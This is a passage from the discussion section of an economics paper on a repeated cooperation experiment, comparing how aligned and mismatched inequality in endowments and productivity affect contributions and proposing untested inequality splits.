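The theory fits these results well. After the guaranteed rounds, δ was 0.5, which is high enough for full cooperation in exactly the three treatments where people contributed more than 70%.

Aligned inequality produced the highest surplus because more of the contributed tokens came from the more productive player. The players contributed almost the same share of their endowments as pairs with equal endowments and unequal productivity. So the experiment shows that unequal endowments can make cooperation more productive, and that a mismatch between endowment and productivity can ruin it. It does not show that inequality raises contributions above the level reached with equal endowments.

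The misaligned pairs also disagreed about what counted as fair. The richer players contributed 39.7% of their endowment and the poorer ones 62.9%. In about one round in eight, both players contributed 25 tokens, which was all of the poorer player's endowment and a third of the richer player's. In the aligned pairs, most richer players matched the proportion their partner gave.

The predicted harm from extreme inequality is still untested, because nobody in the experiment had more than 75% of the total. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the condition allows full cooperation until the more productive player has about 93%, and the best split for sustaining it gives that player about 69%. Testing splits of 69%, 85% and 95% would show whether people's cooperation collapses where the theory predicts.

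These experiments also did not test Perc's comparison of moderate and strong inequality in overlapping groups, where each person belongs to several groups at once. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, but in a pairwise game. Hauser and colleagues varied inequality within isolated pairs, and the experiments on group size gave all members of a group the same endowment and the same return.
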